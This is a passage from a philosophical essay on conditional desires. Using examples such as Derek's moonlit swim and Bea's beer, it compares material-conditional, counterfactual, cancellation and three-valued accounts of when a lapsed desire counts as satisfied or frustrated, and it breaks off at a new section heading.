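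This has some appeal, since on either kind of night what Derek does should match what he feels like doing. It also handles the polite swim better than the material conditional does, because that swim no longer counts as getting what he wanted. But the swim now counts as frustrating his desire, which is hard to accept. At four o'clock Derek was hoping to swim. He wasn't hoping to avoid an unwanted swim, and may never have thought about it. If he ends up in the water with his friends and has a tolerable time, none of his afternoon hopes has been disappointed. The quiet evening at home still counts as a full success, so the pill still works, as long as he stays out of the river afterwards.

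Derek might want both to swim if he still wants to and not to be dragged in if he doesn't. It would be better to treat these as two desires, because they can differ in strength. He may long for the swim and only slightly mind being dragged in. A single desire with the biconditional as its content would have only one strength, so it would be frustrated to the same degree whether the storm kept him ashore or he swam just to be polite, even though the storm would disappoint him much more.

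### All sixteen combinations

No combination of D and p can succeed, as the following count shows. The count isn't taken from the literature, but anyone can check it by hand.

Any content built from D and p with words like "and", "or", "not" and the material "if" is either true or false in each of the four cases, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible patterns of true and false. Longer sentences also have one of these 16 patterns. For example, "Either I swim and still want to, or I neither swim nor want to" has the same pattern as the biconditional.

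Nobody disputes that when Derek keeps his desire, the content must be true if he swims and false if he doesn't. Twelve of the sixteen patterns fail this requirement. They include "I swim only if I still want to" and contents that mention only his wanting, such as "I still want to swim". Both of these examples are true in the storm. The requirement doesn't settle the two cases in which the desire lapses. The content can be true or false in each, so four patterns remain.

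| Content | Kept and got | Kept and not got | Lapsed and got | Lapsed and not got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I swim | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| I still want to, and I swim | Satisfied | Frustrated | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| If I still want to, I swim (or: either I no longer want to, or I swim) | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| I swim if and only if I still want to | Satisfied | Frustrated | Frustrated | Satisfied |
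| *Intuitive verdict* | *Satisfied* | *Frustrated* | *Neither* | *Neither* |

None of the sixteen patterns contains a "neither", so each of the four contents in the table departs from the intuitive verdicts in both of the last two columns. The intuitive verdicts sort the four cases into three groups, but a single proposition can sort them into only two, according to whether it is true or false. The conjunction separates the satisfied case from the rest, and the material conditional separates the frustrated case from the rest, so we would need two propositions to make both distinctions.

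Since the four contents depart from the intuitive verdicts equally often, we can choose between them only by asking which departures are easiest to accept. The plain "I swim" is simple and has defenders. Farokhi Kakesh keeps it and accepts that the quiet evening frustrates Derek's desire. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), a post on the blog where Yetter Chappell discussed his ice cream, describes another defence, by the philosopher Liz Harman. A child who wants to be a fireman when he grows up seems to want this only if he still wants it as an adult. Harman suggests that his desire is really unconditional, and that he hasn't thought it through and assumes he will still want to be a fireman.

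The post objects that treating the child's desire as conditional explains why he is no worse off if he grows up to want something else, and asks what Harman's account explains in return. Harman could answer that a theory of well-being might disregard, for independent reasons, desires that people haven't thought through. But that would be a separate assumption about well-being, and it wouldn't help with Derek. The child may never have considered whether he wants to fight fires as an adult who hates the idea. Derek can easily think the matter through, and he would say that he doesn't want to swim if he no longer feels like it, but he would go on wanting to swim that night.

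Adding further facts to the content allows finer distinctions, but the content is still either true or false on each evening, never "neither". If it could also mention whether someone had drugged Derek's tea, there would be eight cases and 256 patterns. A content of this kind could distinguish a wish that a pill removed from one that faded by itself, which no combination of D and p can do.

The same goes for a conditional with "would", which isn't one of the sixteen because its truth doesn't depend only on what Derek wanted and did. A single proposition as the content can give a "neither" only if it is neither true nor false on some evenings. Shaw mentions Dorothy Edgington's work on whether conditionals have truth conditions as a source for solutions of this kind, but follows McDaniel and Bradley in setting such solutions aside.

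## Building the condition into the content with "would"

The material conditional makes Derek's desire too easy to fulfill, because it becomes true as soon as he loses his wish to swim. "If I still wanted to swim at moonrise, I would swim" is harder to make true. Removing his wish with a pill in his tea isn't enough, since the conditional also depends on the state of the river. So perhaps this is what Derek desires in the afternoon. It is a single proposition, as the standard view requires, and it is one way to understand the conditional contents that Shaw finds in Schiffer and Persson.

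### Judging what would have happened

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis gave the best-known accounts of such conditionals. Both consider the situations where the "if" clause holds and judge the conditional by those most like the actual situation, but Stalnaker assumes that there is always a single most similar one. Lewis doubted this in *Counterfactuals* (1973). On his account, the conditional is true if some situation where both clauses hold is more like the actual one than any where only the "if" clause holds. When several situations tie for most similar, the main clause has to hold in all of them.

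"Would" often suggests that the "if" clause is false, but the clause can be true. A doctor can say "if he had measles, he would have exactly these spots" to support a diagnosis of measles. So we can ask whether Derek's conditional is true on evenings when he still wants to swim. If the actual situation is more like itself than any other situation is, we only have to look at what Derek does on those evenings. His desire is satisfied if he swims and frustrated if the storm keeps him ashore.

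Logicians call this assumption strong centering. Von Fintel begins with a weaker one, on which the actual situation is among the most similar but others may tie with it. The weaker assumption is enough for the storm case but not for the evening when Derek keeps his desire and swims. In some equally similar situation he might twist his ankle on the bank and go home, and the conditional would then be false even though he swam. A defender of the proposal should therefore adopt strong centering.

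### A full fridge and an empty one

A problem arises when the desire lapses. One of McDaniel and Bradley's examples, which Farokhi Kakesh quotes, is a desire now for a beer later. Suppose that at four o'clock Bea wants a beer at eight, if she still wants one then. By eight she no longer wants one and is drinking tea.

If Bea's fridge is full of beer, she would have drunk one if she had still wanted one. The conditional is true, so her desire counts as satisfied, though she has drunk no beer. If the fridge is empty and the shops are shut, she would have gone without even if she had still wanted one. Her desire then counts as frustrated, though she no longer cares about beer and hasn't looked in the fridge. A flatmate who takes the last bottle at five to eight frustrates her desire, and if he puts it back, he satisfies it. Bea lost interest two hours earlier and wouldn't see either act as harming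 or benefiting her.

When someone loses the desire but gets its object anyway, the conditional is usually true. Derek ends up in the river with his friends, so the river was evidently fit for swimming, and he would probably have swum if he had still wanted to. But he might instead have gone alone to his favourite cove, which the council had closed that afternoon, and have joined his friends further upstream only because he had nothing better to do. In that case the conditional is false, so his desire to swim is frustrated even though he swims that night.

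Persson's example also causes difficulty, though its condition isn't the survival of a desire. He wants to travel by train tomorrow, on the understanding that he will be able to experience the journey. Somebody then puts him on a train unconscious. According to the passage that Farokhi Kakesh discusses, this doesn't satisfy his desire. But if we build the condition into the content with "would", the desire is satisfied, because he is already on a train and so would be travelling by train if he were able to experience a journey.

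Even the improvement over the material conditional is smaller than it first looks. If Derek dies in an accident at five o'clock, the most similar situations in which he wants to swim at moonrise are ones in which the accident didn't happen. If the night is calm, he swims in those situations, so his desire counts as satisfied even though he is dead.

### Two identical evenings

Imagine Derek has a twin who lives on another stretch of the same river. They spend the afternoon thinking the same thoughts about the water, lose their wish to swim during equally heavy dinners, and read the same novel until midnight. The only difference is that a locked gate, which the twin never sees, blocks the path to his bathing place. If they had still wanted to swim, Derek would have swum, but the gate would have stopped his twin. So Derek's desire is satisfied and his twin's is frustrated, even though they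 did and felt the same things.

This isn't a decisive objection as it stands. On the standard view, a desire can be satisfied without the person noticing, and two football fans with matching inner lives can differ in whether their teams win. But the fans differ in whether they got something they both wanted, a win for their team. The twins both wanted a swim, but neither got one, and by then neither wanted one. The gate would have mattered to the twin only if he had still wanted to swim that evening.

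Some people do want what the conditional describes. The host of a party may want it to be true that any guest who wanted a beer would get one. She is content if the fridge is full of beer and everybody drinks wine, and embarrassed to find it empty even if nobody has asked for one. Desires for something to be available if needed have this form, and so do many of the desires that lead people to buy insurance. Bea might have such a desire about her own fridge, but at four o'clock she was looking forward to drinking a beer, not just to having one available.

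### Choosing the situations differently

A defender could say that we have been looking at the wrong situations, and we do have some choice about which to consider. Suppose Derek lost his wish to swim because he heard at seven that the river was closed. We can imagine him still wanting to swim despite the news, in which case he stays dry, or we can imagine that the river never closed, in which case he swims. Lewis later suggested that we normally keep the past as it was until shortly before the time in question and then make one small change. This favours the situation in which Derek wants to swim despite the news, so his desire is frustrated. But similarity is a loose notion, and another rule might suit desires better.

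One candidate rule is to consider the evenings Derek would have liked best among those on which he still wants to swim. Von Fintel considers what a rule like this would have to achieve when he asks whether a conditional desire could be an ordinary desire for a conditional to be true. In one of his examples, Dawn is playing roulette, and if 11 doesn't come up, she wants an even number. Suppose her first choice is 11. If she wants it to be true that an even number would come up if 11 didn't, we have to start from the spins she likes best, in which the ball lands on 11, and find the most similar spins in which it doesn't. In those, the ball plausibly lands in the next pocket, but Dawn has no wish about which numbers are next to 11 on the wheel. The conditional would capture her desire only if the most similar spins were always the ones she liked best among those without 11, and ordinary similarity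 doesn't guarantee that.

We could stipulate that only the best evenings count. We would have to exempt evenings on which Derek keeps the desire. Otherwise it would count as satisfied even when a storm stops him from swimming, since there is no storm on the best evenings. With that exemption, the desire is satisfied whenever it lapses, because he swims on the best evenings on which he still wants to. The twins and Bea's two fridges get the same verdict. But the material conditional gives these verdicts too, so the pill in the tea again satisfies the desire as well as a swim does.

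Or we could look only at situations that match the actual one in whether Derek swims. A lapsed desire is then satisfied if he swims and frustrated if he stays at home, just as if its content were "I swim". Other rules will give different results for evenings when the desire lapses. But as long as the conditional is always either true or false, none of them can make the desire neither satisfied nor frustrated.

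### Adding a conjunct

Another repair addresses the case of Bea's full fridge. If the mistake was to count her desire as satisfied by a beer she didn't drink, we can add a requirement that something actually happen.

Suppose the content of Derek's desire is "I still want to swim, and if I still wanted to, I would swim". The first half is true only on evenings when Derek still wants to swim. On those evenings, given strong centering, the second half is true exactly when he swims. So the "would" makes no difference, and the content is equivalent to the plain conjunction "I still want to swim, and I swim". If Derek stops wanting to swim and contentedly stays home, his original desire is still frustrated.

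Suppose instead that the content is "I swim, and if I still wanted to, I would swim". Bea's version requires her to drink the beer, so a full fridge no longer satisfies her desire. But if she loses the desire and drinks nothing, the desire is frustrated, whether or not the fridge is full. The second half of the content matters only when the person gets the thing after losing the desire, and there it makes the proposal worse, because whether Derek's swim with his friends satisfies or frustrates his desire then depends on whether the cove was closed.

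### When the nearest situations disagree

So far every conditional has been true or false, but Stalnaker allows some to be neither. Suppose nobody tosses a coin, and someone says that it would have landed heads if tossed. Situations in which it lands heads seem no closer to the actual one than situations in which it lands tails. Lewis counts the claim as false, along with the claim that it would have landed tails. Stalnaker counts each claim as neither true nor false, because nothing settles which of the tied situations to choose.

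This looks promising, since we want the verdict that the desire is neither fulfilled nor frustrated. Suppose there is one beer in the fridge, and if Bea had still wanted it, she and her flatmate would have tossed a coin for it. She wins the toss in some of the most similar situations where she still wants the beer and loses in others, so the conditional "if Bea had still wanted the beer, she would have got it" has no truth value. But on the standard view, a desire is frustrated whenever its content isn't true. To get the intuitive verdict, the defender also has to amend that view and say that a desire is frustrated only if its content is false.

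Even then, the gap appears in the wrong cases. Bea loses her desire in all three cases, and that loss was supposed to be the reason for saying that the desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. But this result follows only in the case where her chances of a beer depended on a coin. Her desire is satisfied if the fridge was full and frustrated if it was empty.

If Derek has in fact lost his desire, one could consider every possible evening on which he kept it, including stormy ones, so that the situations always disagree. This gives all four intuitive verdicts, but similarity no longer plays any part. The result is a conditional that lacks a truth value whenever its "if" clause is false, which is a separate proposal and does not need "would".

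The table assumes strong centering throughout. "Varies" means that the verdict depends on what would have happened if Derek had kept the desire.

| Proposal | Kept and got | Kept and not got | Lapsed and got | Lapsed and not got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If I still wanted to, I would swim | Satisfied | Frustrated | Varies, usually satisfied | Varies |
| The same, judged by the best evenings if the desire lapses | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Satisfied |
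| The same, judged by evenings that match in whether he swims | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| I still want to, and if I still wanted to, I would | Satisfied | Frustrated | Frustrated | Frustrated |
| I swim, and if I still wanted to, I would | Satisfied | Frustrated | Varies, usually satisfied | Frustrated |
| If I still wanted to, I would, with gaps for ties | Satisfied | Frustrated | Varies, "neither" only for ties | Varies, "neither" only for ties |
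| *Intuitive verdict* | *Satisfied* | *Frustrated* | *Neither* | *Neither* |

### The same problem for intentions

Intentions raise a parallel difficulty, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to desires about one's own future desires. Lennertz's baseball fan intended to go to the game if Kershaw was likely to pitch. Suppose instead that the fan intends to go if Kershaw pitches. If Kershaw doesn't pitch and the fan stays home, he has neither carried out his intention nor failed to.

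If he intended the material conditional to be true, he succeeded without doing anything, because Kershaw didn't pitch, and he could have guaranteed success by injuring Kershaw. If he intended that he would go if Kershaw pitched, his success depends on facts such as whether his car would have started. If the battery was flat, he failed to do what he intended, even though he didn't need to go anywhere and never found out about the battery.

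The "would" content also gets wrong what he has reason to do. Before the team is announced, it makes sense for him to charge the battery. Once he learns that Kershaw isn't playing, he has no reason to, at least not for the sake of this intention. But it is still false that he would have gone if Kershaw had pitched, and charging the battery in time would make it true. Someone who intended that conditional to be true would therefore still have a reason to charge the battery.

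Luca Ferrero, in "Conditional Intentions" (2009), asks what it takes to carry out such an intention. Kirk Ludwig, in "What Are Conditional Intentions?" (2015), describes a conditional intention as a commitment to a contingency plan. That fits the fan well, because a contingency plan requires nothing further of him once the contingency has failed to arise. The parallel won't persuade someone who already accepts the odd verdicts about Bea's fridge, but that person must now accept similar verdicts about what people have managed to do.

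### Conditionals that depend on information

Another kind of conditional seems to depend on information, as "likely" does in Lennertz's example. Whether Kershaw is likely to pitch depends on whose information we use. He may be likely to pitch given the morning paper and unlikely to given what the team doctor knows. To judge this kind of conditional, we add the "if" clause to a body of information and see whether the main clause follows. Perhaps Derek wants "if I still want to swim, I swim" to hold in this sense. If so, we have to decide whose information counts.

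The conditional shouldn't be evaluated relative to Derek's own information at four o'clock. He assumes that the river will be open and that nothing will stop him, so given what he believes, he swims if he still wants to. Relative to that information, the conditional is true before the evening begins and stays true whatever happens later. His desire would then be satisfied in all four cases, including the storm.

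Using the full facts at moonrise works better when Derek keeps the desire. But when he has lost it, those facts include that he no longer wants to swim, so adding that he still wants to produces a contradiction. If everything follows from a contradiction, the conditional is true on every such evening, just as the material conditional was. If the conditional instead has no truth value, we are back to the separate proposal that didn't use "would". The remaining option is to remove the fact that Derek lost the desire, along with whatever depends on it, before adding that he kept it. The facts about the river and Bea's fridge stay in, so her desire is again satisfied if the fridge is full and frustrated if it is empty.

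## Allowing a third outcome: cancelled desires

If a desire has one content, and that content is always true or false, no choice of content can make the desire neither satisfied nor frustrated. McDaniel and Bradley conclude that a desire doesn't have just one content. On their account, desire relates a person to two propositions. One is the object, which for Derek is simply "I swim". The other is the condition, which for him is "I still want to swim", and which determines whether the desire applies. This allows three outcomes:

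- The desire is satisfied if the condition and the object are both true.
- It is frustrated if the condition is true and the object is false.
- It is cancelled if the condition is false, whether or not the object is true.

Unconditional desires, like the young Parfit's desire to be a poet, also have a condition, which *Desires with Presuppositions* describes as the trivial proposition "that any old thing is the case". This condition always holds, so an unconditional desire is never cancelled. It is satisfied if its object is true and frustrated if not, as on the standard view. The new account therefore differs from the standard view only for desires whose condition can fail.

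| Case | Condition: he still wants to swim | Object: he swims | Derek's desire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept and got | True | True | Satisfied |
| Kept and not got | True | False | Frustrated |
| Lapsed and got | False | True | Cancelled |
| Lapsed and not got | False | False | Cancelled |

These outcomes match the intuitive verdicts because two propositions can capture both distinctions, while the conjunction and the material conditional could each capture only one.

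McDaniel and Bradley introduced the third outcome to match the verdicts, so matching them isn't much of an achievement by itself. We would like some independent reason to think that desires can be cancelled. McDaniel and Bradley offer comparisons with bets and with statements about things that don't exist.

### Bets and the king of France

Suppose a friend bets Derek ten pounds that he will swim at moonrise if he still wants to. If he does still want to, she wins if he swims and loses if he doesn't. If he no longer wants to, the bet is cancelled and nobody pays. This differs from a bet that the material conditional is true, which she would win if he lost interest. People who bet care about this difference, so there is reason to recognize it apart from Derek's case. McDaniel and Bradley suggest that a desire is cancelled in the same way when its condition fails.

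The other comparison is with a dispute about "the king of France is wise". Bertrand Russell thought this was false, because it implies that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that someone who makes the statement presupposes that there is a king, rather than asserting it, and that because there is no king, the question of whether it is true or false doesn't arise. McDaniel and Bradley say something similar about a man who wants a beer later but has lost the desire by then. In a passage that Farokhi Kakesh quotes, they write that his earlier desire rested on a false presupposition, so the question of whether it is satisfied or frustrated "simply does not arise".

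The bet is the better comparison for Derek. Strawson's speaker mistakenly thinks that France has a king, but Derek needn't be mistaken about anything. At four o'clock he may think it quite likely that he will no longer want to swim by moonrise, and want to swim then only if he still wants to. Similarly, people who make conditional bets usually don't know whether the condition will hold.

Strawson's example fits the child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. But if Strawson is right, we can explain this child's desire without a second proposition. "Santa has a nice Christmas" is already neither true nor false, because there is no Santa. A desire with this as its only content would be neither satisfied nor frustrated, if a desire is frustrated only when its content is false. "I swim", however, is true or false whatever Derek feels like at moonrise, so desires like his give a much stronger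 reason to add a second proposition.

McDaniel and Bradley also write that when a desire is cancelled, "it is as if the desire never happened", though only "in an important respect". The qualification is needed because Derek's desire led him to look for his towel and turn down an invitation to dinner, and losing the desire later doesn't undo either action. Similarly, two people still made a bet even if it is later off.

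Derek's desire is not cancelled when he loses it, because its condition concerns what he wants at moonrise, and he may want to swim again by then.

### How a condition differs from an object

The people who make a bet set its condition by agreeing on the terms. A desire involves no such agreement, so something about Derek's state of mind must make "I still want to swim" a condition of his desire rather than part of its object.

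One plausible answer is that he would react differently to news about each. If he learns at four o'clock that the river will be closed at moonrise, he will be disappointed and may look for somewhere else to swim. If he learns that he will have lost interest by then, he will drop the plan and won't look for a way to stay interested. Someone who wanted a good appetite for a banquet would react to losing her appetite as Derek reacts to the closed river, which suggests that having an appetite is part of what she wants.

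According to McDaniel and Bradley, if someone desires P on condition Q, they prefer Q with P to Q without P. Derek, for example, prefers an evening when he still wants to swim and does to one when he still wants to swim but doesn't. But Yetter Chappell's example of the chocolate craving showed that someone can have such a preference without having the desire. Bradley suggests that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, which is vague.

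A conditional preference compares situations in which the condition holds only with each other, not with situations in which it fails. In the comments on *Desires with Presuppositions*, Yetter Chappell suggests, more precisely, that a conditional desire may also require the person to prefer that the desire be satisfied rather than cancelled. Someone who would like chocolate if she had a craving, but would rather not have the craving at all, would then have the conditional preference but not the conditional desire.

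Yetter Chappell's suggestion seems to exclude too much. A patient may want an anaesthetic if she has to have an operation, though she would much rather avoid the operation. On this suggestion, she doesn't have a conditional desire for the anaesthetic, however firmly she asks for it. Another commenter on the post is willing to accept this kind of result. He would prefer to die quickly if he had a disease that would otherwise kill him slowly and painfully, but he doesn't think this gives him a desire to die quickly.

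Derek is a harder case for the suggestion. If he doesn't care whether his wish to swim lasts, he may be equally happy with an evening when it lasts and he swims and one when it fades and he reads. In that case he doesn't prefer satisfaction to cancellation, so the suggestion implies that he has no conditional desire, even though his is the standard example of one. This may be less of a problem for Yetter Chappell, who proposes the test for a theory of which desires matter, not of what we ordinarily call desires.

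### An unfinished condition

The condition of Derek's afternoon desire is that he will still want to swim when the moon rises. But on McDaniel and Bradley's account, every desire has a condition as well as an object, so his desire at moonrise must have a condition too. Until we say what it is, we haven't fully stated the condition of his afternoon desire.

Shaw reports that McDaniel and Bradley recognise this difficulty. Derek's desire depends on another desire that will itself be conditional, so they give a more complex analysis. Shaw thinks this complexity is a reason to prefer his own view, which distinguishes several senses of "satisfied" and doesn't need a third outcome. We can judge how serious the complexity is by trying different ways of completing the condition.

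The obvious way is to give the moonrise desire the same condition as the afternoon desire. Derek would then want to swim on condition that at moonrise he wants to swim on condition that at moonrise he wants to swim, and so on without end. The regress is harmful because we can never fully state what has to be true at moonrise.

Derek could avoid it by thinking "provided that this desire lasts", which refers to his desire without describing its condition. But then the very same desire must last. If he ends up swimming for the moonlight and not for the cold water, his afternoon desire may be cancelled even though he enjoys the swim.

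Requiring the moonrise desire to be unconditional would also stop the regress. But suppose that at moonrise Derek wants to swim only if the river is clean. The river is clean, so he swims. He kept his desire and got what he wanted, but under this requirement his afternoon desire counts as cancelled, because his moonrise desire was conditional.

We could instead allow the moonrise desire to have any condition. That gives the right result when the river is clean. If the river is filthy, however, Derek's moonrise desire is cancelled, and he stays at home without regret. He still wanted to swim at moonrise on some condition, so the condition of his afternoon desire is met, and because he didn't swim, that desire is frustrated. It is hard to see why the filthy river should frustrate his afternoon desire for the swim when it only cancels his moonrise desire for the same swim.

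We can fix this by also requiring the condition of the moonrise desire to be true. The condition of the afternoon desire is then "at moonrise I want to swim on some condition, and that condition is true". If the river is clean, Derek swims and both desires are satisfied, but if the river is filthy, both are cancelled.

One problem remains if Derek's desire lasts unchanged until moonrise, so that it still has this complex condition, and he has no other desire to swim. The condition is then true if it is true, and false if it is false. The sentence "this sentence is true" has the same problem, since we can call it true or false without contradicting ourselves and have no basis for choosing. So the account would leave open whether Derek's desire applies, even though he plainly wants to swim.

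The best reply is that at moonrise Derek wants to swim right then, so he doesn't need to allow for a change of mind. His desire may still be conditional on the river's being clean, or it may be unconditional, but it is no longer conditional on its own persistence. Whether the condition of his afternoon desire is met then depends on what he wants at moonrise and what the river is like, and we can establish both without circularity.

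So the account can avoid the regress, at least for a desire about a particular time. Tom's desire to eat is harder, because it isn't about a particular time. If he loses his appetite and never eats, we have to decide which time his condition was about. We might choose dinner time, or the last moment he could have eaten, but nothing in his hunger seems to favour either.

The repaired condition is also much more complicated than anything Derek has in mind when he thinks about the river. This isn't a decisive objection, because a desire could have a condition that the person couldn't spell out, just as people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. But Shaw is right that the complexity counts against the repaired condition. If a simpler account explained the four cases equally well, we would have little reason to attribute such a condition to Derek.

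### One content with three values

Another way to get a third outcome is to keep a single content but allow it to be neither true nor false. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a conditional that works this way in the 1930s. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's formulation, "C if A" has the same truth value as C when A is true, and is undefined when A is false.

Suppose "I swim if I still want to" works this way and is the content of Derek's desire. The content is true if he keeps the desire and swims, false if he keeps it and doesn't swim, and undefined if he loses it. If we count a desire as frustrated only when its content is false, we get all four intuitive verdicts. Unlike a conditional with "would", this one doesn't depend on whether the river was open on an evening when Derek didn't want to swim.

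Other philosophers have developed related ideas without giving the conditional a third truth value in quite this way. Nuel Belnap, in "Conditional Assertion and Restricted Quantification" (1970), treats "if A, C" as a conditional assertion, in which the speaker asserts C if A is true and nothing if A is false. Dorothy Edgington argues that conditionals don't have truth conditions, and that to accept "if A, C" is to be confident of C on the supposition that A. Her view fits the thought that Derek's desire is conditional, but it doesn't help the standard view, on which the desire must have a proposition as its content.

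De Finetti's conditional also gives plausible results about probability. Suppose that at four o'clock there is a 40% chance that Derek will still want to swim at moonrise, and that if he does, there is a 75% chance that he will swim. Then there is a 60% chance he loses the desire, a 30% chance he keeps it and swims, and a 10% chance he keeps it and doesn't swim.

The material conditional is true unless Derek keeps the desire and doesn't swim, so its probability is 60% + 30% = 90%. For the three-valued conditional, Schwarz describes a rule based only on the cases in which it is true or false. These cases have a total probability of 40%, and those in which it is true have a probability of 30%, so the conditional's probability is 30/40, or 75%. This is the probability that Derek swims given that he still wants to, which his friend would also use to work out fair odds for her conditional bet.

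Now suppose a heavy lunch halves the chance that Derek will still want to swim, from 40% to 20%, but leaves him 75% likely to swim if he wants to. The probability of the material conditional rises to 80% + 15% = 95%, so if Derek wanted the material conditional to be true, the lunch would be good news. The probability of the three-valued conditional stays at 75%, which fits better, since Derek wouldn't be pleased to hear that he will probably lose interest.

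This agreement with conditional probability is hard to get in other ways. In 1976 David Lewis proved that, outside trivial cases, no conditional that is always either true or false can have a probability that always equals the probability of C given A. Schwarz points out that the three-valued approach escapes this result because its conditional is sometimes neither true nor false.

### What each account gives up

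McDaniel and Bradley's account and the three-valued account agree about all four cases. Both change the standard view's second clause, that a desire is frustrated whenever it isn't satisfied. McDaniel and Bradley also give up the first clause, since they think a desire relates a person to two propositions. The three-valued account keeps the first clause but gives up the assumption that every proposition is either true or false.

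Once we allow contents to be undefined, we need rules for combining them. Suppose Derek wants to swim at moonrise if he still feels like it, and to read if he doesn't. If we join the two conditionals with "and", then each evening one or the other is undefined. Under the rule de Finetti used, an "and" sentence is true only if both parts are true. So the combined sentence is never true, and Derek's desire is never satisfied, even on an evening when he still wants to swim and does.

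Belnap's rule avoids this by ignoring the undefined part, so the whole is true if the other part is true. But it lets Derek's desire be satisfied too easily. Suppose he wants to swim if he still feels like it and wants his sister to pass her driving test today. If he loses interest in swimming and she passes, the combined content is true, although only one of the two things he wanted has happened.

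The simplest response is that Derek has two desires in each example, and one can be satisfied while the other is neither satisfied nor frustrated. A defender of three values can say this too, but will still need rules for "and" in other contexts. McDaniel and Bradley can leave the rules for "and" as they are, because their propositions are always true or false.

The three-valued account has an advantage with attitudes other than desire. Derek may want to swim if he still feels like it, and also believe that he will swim if he still feels like it. He seems to want and believe the same thing, and the three-valued account allows this. McDaniel and Bradley have to add a second proposition to explain each kind of conditional attitude. They extend their account to conditional intentions, promises and commands, and it works well for the baseball fan, whose intention to go if Kershaw pitches is cancelled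 if Kershaw doesn't. But each extension is a further claim about a different attitude.

The unfinished condition is a problem for both accounts. If the content of Derek's desire is "I swim if I still want to", then "still want to" refers to a desire whose content is also conditional, and we have much the same choices as before about what that content is.

If we consider only desires like Derek's, McDaniel and Bradley's account seems to be the smaller change, since it revises the theory of desire but not logic. Someone who already thinks that everyday conditionals have three values will reasonably consider the change to logic smaller. Both accounts assume that the "neither" verdicts are correct. Shaw and Farokhi Kakesh deny that we need a third outcome to explain those verdicts.

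### Outweighed or cancelled?

The idea that desires can have conditions is easy to apply too widely, as Yetter Chappell warns in *Desires with Presuppositions*. He argues that a billion deaths would outweigh the desire for Bob to be happy rather than cancel it. Bradley accepted this and added that he and McDaniel had tried to qualify their use of the idea late in their paper. Their basic account can easily accommodate the correction by treating the desire for Bob to be happy as having a trivial condition, so that it is frustrated if he is unhappy.

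The correction limits what the account can explain. McDaniel and Bradley apply the account to Richard Wollheim's puzzle about democracy. A voter wants policy A, but she also wants the government to adopt whatever the majority chooses, and the majority chooses policy B. She now seems to want both policies, though the government can't adopt both. If she had wanted A only on condition that the majority chose it, the vote would have cancelled that desire and removed the conflict. But many people who lose a vote accept the result and still wish they had won. It is more natural to say that their respect for the vote outweighs their desire for A, which is frustrated.

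Yetter Chappell sees no reason to avoid the distinction by using "desire" only for what a person wants on balance, because he would still be sorry about Bob. That usage would also obscure the difference between two of Derek's evenings. When Derek misses his swim to stay at the hospital with a sick friend, he gives up something he still wants, but when he has lost interest and reads at home, he gives up nothing.

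The same event can outweigh a desire on one occasion and cancel it on another. If Derek hears that his friend is ill, he may go to the hospital still wishing that he could swim, or he may no longer want to swim. His afternoon desire is frustrated if the wish remains and cancelled if it has gone, so we can't tell which has happened from the event alone.

A desire that fades gradually raises a harder problem. Suppose that in the afternoon Derek longed to swim at moonrise, but when moonrise comes a storm keeps him at home. If he still has the faintest wish to swim, the storm frustrates his strong afternoon desire. If he has no wish left, that desire is cancelled. So a tiny difference in how he feels at moonrise decides whether a strong desire is frustrated or cancelled. McDaniel and Bradley could say that a desire applies to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how much of it remains. But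 a proposition that is simply true or false can't supply these degrees, so their account would need something more than a second proposition.

### When the condition is only likely

The idea that a condition is always a proposition faces a different difficulty when likelihood is part of the condition, as when Derek wants to have his towel with him if he is likely to want a swim. Being unsure whether a condition will hold doesn't alone create this difficulty. Derek may have no idea whether he will still want to swim at moonrise, but "I still want to swim" will be true or false when the time comes.

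Lennertz discusses a baseball fan who intends to go to the game if it is likely that Kershaw pitches. Perhaps to think this likely is just to be fairly confident that Kershaw will pitch, and not to believe a further proposition about likelihood. If so, McDaniel and Bradley's account has no second proposition to use as the condition. Lennertz argues that, on a natural view of statements about likelihood, the fan's attitude looks different from ordinary conditional attitudes, and he generalises the notion of a conditional attitude to cover it.

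We could apply this to desire by letting a condition be either a proposition or a level of confidence. Perhaps Derek's desire to have his towel applies if he is at least 70% confident that he will want a swim. Suppose he is 80% confident but forgets the towel, and at moonrise he doesn't want to swim. His desire for the towel is frustrated, even though he has no use for it. If he had been only 20% confident and then longed to swim, the desire would have been cancelled, even though he would have been glad of the towel.

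These results may sound odd, but we should expect them if the condition is about likelihood. Derek could also have a different desire, to have the towel if he actually wants a swim. That desire would be cancelled on the first evening and frustrated on the second.

A condition about confidence also has to specify whose confidence counts, and when. Derek may be 80% confident at four o'clock and only 30% confident after a heavy dinner. If the desire is supposed to guide his packing, the relevant confidence is presumably his own when he leaves the house, since that is when he has to decide whether to take the towel.

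## Keeping two outcomes: different senses of "satisfied"

We need a third outcome only if a lapsed desire is neither satisfied nor frustrated. The evidence that it is neither is that both words sound wrong when applied to it. But "satisfied" has more than one sense, and a sentence that sounds wrong in one sense may be true in another. Shaw and Farokhi Kakesh both defend the standard view on these grounds, though they distinguish the senses differently. If either is right, "I swim" can be the whole content of Derek's desire after all. Shaw doesn't accept the standard view himself and argues only that lapsed desires are no reason to give it up.

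### Three senses

Shaw starts from the double use of phrases like "Tom's desire". If we call Tom's desire unattainable, we mean that he can't have what he wants, but if we call it intense, we are describing his state of mind. "Satisfied" can apply to either, and it has two meanings when it applies to the state of mind. That makes three senses:

- What Tom wants is satisfied if it is true. If he wants to eat, this just means that he eats.
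- Tom's state of desire is satisfied if its content is true, in the way that a belief is true if its content is.
- Tom's state of desire is satisfied if it ends in its normal way, as hunger ends by eating.

When what Tom wants is true, the content of his desire is nearly always true too, and vice versa. Whether a desire ends normally depends instead on what happens to the desire itself. Merely ending it isn't enough, since a pill can end hunger without satisfying it. Whether hunger ends normally depends on how the body's mechanisms for starting and stopping it are meant to work, so pills wouldn't satisfy hunger even if most people used them to get rid of it. Eating sets off satiation, which includes a feeling of fullness and changes in thought, attention and the senses.

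Someone with an insatiable hunger can satisfy a desire in one sense but not the other. They want to eat and are eating, so the content of the desire is true, but the desire doesn't end. A reviewer suggested to Shaw that this person also wants to feel full, and that this second, unsatisfied desire explains the case. Shaw replies that people often quell their hunger with a snack because dinner will be late. They don't feel full afterwards, but they seem to have satisfied their desire for the time being, so it is doubtful that wanting to eat always includes wanting to feel full.

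### Tom's two evenings

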